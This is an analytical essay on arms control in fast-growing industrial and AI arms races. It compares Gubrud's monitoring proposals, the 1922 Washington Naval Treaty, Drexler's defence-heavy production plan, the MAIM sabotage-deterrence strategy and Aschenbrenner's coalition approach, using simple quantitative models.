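Gubrud accepted that people would dismiss a ban on making weapons with molecular machines as unverifiable. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* he proposed limiting the quantity of arms, which would be the hardest thing to hide. States would promise not to produce weapons in enormous numbers or prepare the facilities for doing so. He argued that this "is not an unverifiable commitment". Each state would let its treaty partners keep agreed monitoring equipment on its territory.

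If industry doubled every year, monitors would probably have enough time to find a hidden plant. At the speeds Gubrud describes, a build-up could take a day, so stability would depend almost entirely on the promise not to prepare facilities for mass-producing arms. That promise could work for early molecular machines, which he expected to need special facilities. It would be much harder to apply to robots, because a factory that can switch from tractors to missile parts is already such a facility.

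Gubrud wanted states to agree on arms control before any large confrontation, since it is easier to accept monitors in peacetime than to stop a race and then ask for them. He warned that even a threat of force could make states withdraw from a weak agreement. If two equal states both started arming on the day one of them withdrew, neither would gain an advantage. If one had secretly started three months earlier, its lead would be small if productive capacity doubled yearly but very large if it doubled monthly. He also thought agreement would be politically difficult, because arms control has little support apart from public fear of war, and that fear is weakest when agreement would be easiest.

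He thought some first steps were possible in 1997. One was a general treaty against putting weapons in orbit or attacking objects in space from the ground. Another was to settle who owns the resources of the oceans and space before anyone had the machines to exploit them. He also wanted nuclear disarmament to continue, even though he had argued that nuclear weapons might steady a later confrontation.

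In the long run, Gubrud saw no alternative to an integrated international security system, "in effect a single global regime". He did not want a world government that could become a tyranny, so countries would agree on common laws and keep the right to make local ones. But he did not explain how a joint force could be strong enough to stop its largest member without being able to dominate everyone else.

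Such a force would also have to keep pace with its members' industry. Suppose it had four times as many weapons as its largest member could make in a year. That member could match the joint force with a single year's production once its industry had doubled twice. The members would have to keep enlarging the force or give the joint authority some control over their factories. Such control would make unequal growth matter less, because a fast-growing country could no longer decide alone what its factories made. Without it, limits on arms would still let the faster-growing country get steadily closer to a successful breakout.

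### Fixed ratios and the Washington Naval Treaty

Rivals could instead fix the balance between them in numbers. The five largest naval powers did this in the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922. The United States, Britain and Japan had all planned large new fleets after the First World War, although Britain could hardly afford one and the American public did not want one. The treaty set these limits, in tons of displacement:

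| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. To meet the limits, the United States had to give up 30 ships it had built or planned, Britain 23 and Japan 17. With a few exceptions, no country could start building a replacement for ten years, and governments had to tell each other when they authorised one.

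The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 worked well for battleships. Britain began two that December, as the treaty allowed, but then Britain, the United States and Japan began no more until 1937. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the pause to the end of 1936. A battleship took about three years to build in a yard that foreigners could usually find, so a government that started early would have gained little before the others noticed.

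Competition moved to cruisers, which the Washington treaty limited in size but not in number. No cruiser could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, and navies soon treated these limits as the standard design. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on cruiser numbers. The London treaty limited them for Britain, the United States and Japan, but some breaches were hard to see from outside. Italy built cruisers of more than 11,000 tons, and no inspector could check their tonnage. Japan gave its Mogami-class cruisers 6-inch guns, which the rules allowed, but designed the ships to take 8-inch guns later and fitted them once the treaties had lapsed.

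The ratios survived at first even though the countries' industries were very unequal. Japan's navy wanted 70 per cent of the American total, but the country's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60 because he expected the United States to win an unrestricted race. Japan also gained from a ban on new American and British bases in much of the western Pacific, which would make it harder for their fleets to fight near Japan. Many Japanese officers never accepted the lower ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which expired two years later. The other powers' only remedy was to build more ships. American industry was still much larger than Japan's, so Japan's departure owed more to ambition and resentment than to any change in relative capacity.

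The treaty put no limit on shipyards, but the pause weakened them. Firms that made heavy guns and armour had few orders, and by the late 1930s Britain had to buy some of its armour plate from Czechoslovakia. A ban on making missiles would not weaken general-purpose factories in this way, because they could still make tractors and more factories. Like the truck-making state in the missile example, a country could obey the limit for years while its ability to break the limit kept growing.

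A ratio for capacity itself would avoid this problem but would require a very large sacrifice. If one of two equal countries could double its industry every 12 months and the other every 15, the faster one would have to slow to the other's pace, and after ten years it would have only a quarter of the industry it could have had. It would give up hospitals and houses as well as missiles, and its government would have to justify that every year. The slower country could also doubt that the restraint would last.

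States might find it easier to cap the few facilities that only weapons production needs, such as large casting pits for rocket motors and plants that fill warheads with explosive. Inspectors could find and count many of these, and civilian growth could continue. The cap would delay a buildup by as long as a state needed to build more of these facilities. A battleship took about three years to build, but Iran greatly expanded its casting pits in little more than a year. The cap would not limit small drones, which need no casting pits.

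### Building far more defence than attack

Drexler proposes that states could keep making weapons but shift most of their production to defence. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* he argues that AI will let states design, produce and deploy complex systems very quickly. Rivals could then deploy defences in huge numbers while verifying that neither was building much for attack. He wants experts in rival countries to prepare detailed plans together. He does not ask governments to change course now, but the plans would let them switch when they become frightened enough of the race. The switch might take years, or only months in some scenarios.

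Drexler thinks it is misleading to ask whether a technology favours attack or defence, as strategists usually do, because the question assumes that states deploy both on a similar scale. A defence that is much less efficient than the attack can still hold if there is far more of it.

His claim is easy to put into figures. Suppose each state agrees to spend no more than a share s of its arms budget on attacking weapons and spends the rest on defence. Let c be the cost-exchange ratio and k the size of the rival's budget compared with the defender's. The defender can afford to meet every attacking weapon if

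s ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + c × k)

| Cost-exchange ratio | Largest share for attack, equal budgets | Largest share if the rival's budget is four times as big |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (interceptor drones against Shaheds) | 91% | 71% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 6% |
| 8 (PAC-3s against ballistic missiles) | 11% | 3% |

States could defend against cheap drones with hardly any help from a treaty. To defend against ballistic missiles, two equal states would each have to keep spending on offensive weapons below about a ninth of their arms budget. If one state's budget then grew to four times the other's, the limit for both would have to fall to 3 per cent. The arrangement can therefore survive unequal growth only if the faster-growing state keeps accepting tighter limits. The figures also assume that the defences are in the right places and that a government can accept the few weapons that get through, which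 it could not do if those weapons were nuclear.

Monitors would still have to act fairly quickly. Suppose that each state has spent 90 units on defence and 10 on attack, the cost-exchange ratio is 4, and each now spends 50 units a year. If one suddenly puts its whole budget into attack and the other immediately puts everything into defence, then after only four months the attacker will have more weapons than the defender can stop. If the ratio were 0.1, the attacker would never reach that point.

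The proposal's biggest practical problem is preventing defensive weapons from being used to attack. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler calls for "precisely constrained" weapons and draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that states have least to fear from each other when defence has the advantage and anyone can tell a defensive weapon from an offensive one. A buried mine or a fixed gun is easy to recognise as defensive. An interceptor with fuel for 20 kilometres cannot hit a city 200 kilometres away, but its owner could move it within range by lorry.

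Limits in software are much weaker. A drone that can steer itself into another drone can probably learn to hit a bus, and its owner could send new instructions to a million of them overnight. Even specialised interceptors have had other uses. The United States destroyed one of its own satellites with an SM-3 in 2008, and Russia has fired S-300 air-defence missiles at ground targets in Ukraine. Inspectors would do better to check a weapon's fuel tank, warhead and location than to trust its software.

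A shield that cannot attack may still help an attacker by blocking retaliation. The first state to complete its defences might be tempted to use its remaining missiles before its rival caught up. To avoid this, both states would have to build their defences in matching steps and cut their offensive weapons as they went.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of expert papers, the political scientist James Fearon supports part of Drexler's case. He guesses that advanced AI would favour defence on land, because attackers have to cross open ground and expose themselves to better-aimed fire. He is much more doubtful about defence against nuclear weapons. If missile defence became nearly perfect, states would have a strong reason to deliver bombs in other ways, such as smuggling small ones into enemy territory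 or releasing them in underwater drones near ports.

An advantage of Drexler's plan is that governments would not have to agree on a punishment for every small breach, because a few hidden missiles would be of little use against a thick shield. Drexler also expects the dangers of the race to push reluctant states towards a deal. If a state understood that mutual security was possible and still refused it, he would take this as a sign of hostile intent and a reason for its rival to arm harder. But a state might also refuse because it doubted that the shield would work. Drexler gives such a state little detail to check, since his case for feasibility rests on the general claim that well-placed advanced AI "can thwart anything".

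### Threatening to sabotage the other side's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on threats of sabotage instead of limits. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. Each would sabotage the other's project first and, knowing this, neither would try to build it alone. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already roughly describes the position of the United States and China.

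The sabotage would begin with spying and covert interference, such as corrupting an AI model during training. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply with malicious software, then bomb the centre, and finally threaten targets unconnected with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear to each other, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, so that such attacks don't start a larger war. The threat of sabotage would also give states a reason to accept inspections, which could show that a data centre was only running ordinary services. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect this standoff to last for decades.

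Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 per cent chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months and, if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25 per cent.

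Several doubts in Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* concern the lack of a clear red line. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a country could enlarge its AI projects in many small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Delaney replies that vague threats can also deter. Russia, for example, is cautious even though it does not know exactly what would make NATO shoot down one of its aircraft. Small acts of sabotage could also show where the line was before anyone used missiles. China might still hold back for fear of retaliation, and the United States might not believe its warnings.

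The standoff also depends on the projects staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if a state managed to protect its projects from hacking and sabotage anyway, its rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which would make the situation dangerously unstable. A country with a lead in AI would probably be the first to find such protection, so the threat would weaken as the gap between the countries grew, when the weaker side most needed it.

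Sabotage would work much less well against factories. The largest data centres are few and fragile, whereas an industry has thousands of sites, and the surviving ones can rebuild the others. If an attack destroys a share x of an industry and the rest keeps growing at its old rate, the delay is

doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − x))

Destroying half of an industry that doubles every year sets it back by one year, and destroying 90 per cent sets it back by 3.3 years. If the industry doubles every month, the same attacks set it back by only one month and 3.3 months. To stop the growth, the attacker would have to wage a permanent war, destroying half of the industry in every doubling time.

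An attacker could gain more time by hitting a plant essential to the rest of the industry, such as its only source of motors or chips. A state that feared this could build spare plants, and could build more of them as it grew. Israel's strikes on Iran's propellant mixers in June 2025 gained only about half a year.

The restraints that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for AI projects would also be hard to apply to an industrial race. Governments can put a data centre in a desert, but they cannot move a country's power stations and steelworks away from its people. There is no obvious point at which an industry's growth becomes a reason for war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that superpowers compete in making drones and AI chips instead of seeking a monopoly on capable AI, so they are not trying to prevent industrial competition. Their strategy might delay a race between robot factories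 by delaying the AI that would run them, but once good enough AI was in wide use, attacks on new AI projects would no longer slow the factories.

### Winning first and then setting terms

Aschenbrenner has little faith in agreements between rivals of similar strength. He thinks Cold War reductions were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme could not have upset the balance. In a close race to superintelligence, a few months of cheating could be decisive. He wants a coalition of democracies, led by the United States, to build a lead of about two years. It could then use perhaps six months of that lead to make its AI safe.

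Once it was clear the coalition would win, it would offer China and other rivals a deal. The coalition would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, the rivals would accept its rules on safety and on who could have the most dangerous technology. If the deal covered factories, the coalition could demand inspections without necessarily opening its own plants, and it would have the strength to punish breaches. This proposal relies on unequal growth, which threatens the other proposals.

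The main objection is that a rival might attack before the coalition had won. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that satellites could easily find a huge American project in the desert, and that China would not "sit idle" as the project neared success. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first, at least at first. His offer is partly meant to prevent a last desperate attack, but the rival has little reason to accept it until the outcome is clear, and by then it may have only a short time left in which an attack could work.

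The rival would also have to believe that the coalition would keep its promise after winning, when nobody could force it to. Delaney mentions that the United States could write a rule into its AI systems forbidding them to help overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts that it would.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller describes three ways to prevent such an attack. A state can protect or hide the targets, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival, for example by sharing technology. Hiding a project makes it harder to bomb but also more frightening, and a state cannot easily retaliate for sabotage if it does not know who was responsible. Mueller also thinks China might not attack. It might prefer to wait while American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then steal or copy their results and put them to use faster.

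Fearon doubts that victory would give the coalition as much power as Aschenbrenner expects. He argues that a vastly better arms industry does not let a country conquer a state with well-protected nuclear weapons, or even coerce it very much, so North Korea, for example, could still refuse the coalition's demands. Aschenbrenner answers that a large enough lead would allow the coalition to destroy or disarm those weapons. His plan for peace therefore depends on the same uncertain prospect of a nearly perfect disarming strike.

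He also cites as a precedent the United States' offer to help other countries with peaceful atomic energy if they gave up the bomb. That bargain persuaded many countries, but it did not restrain the main rival, the Soviet Union. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union rejected its plan for international control and built its own bomb. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, when both countries had thousands of warheads and wanted to keep them from everyone else.
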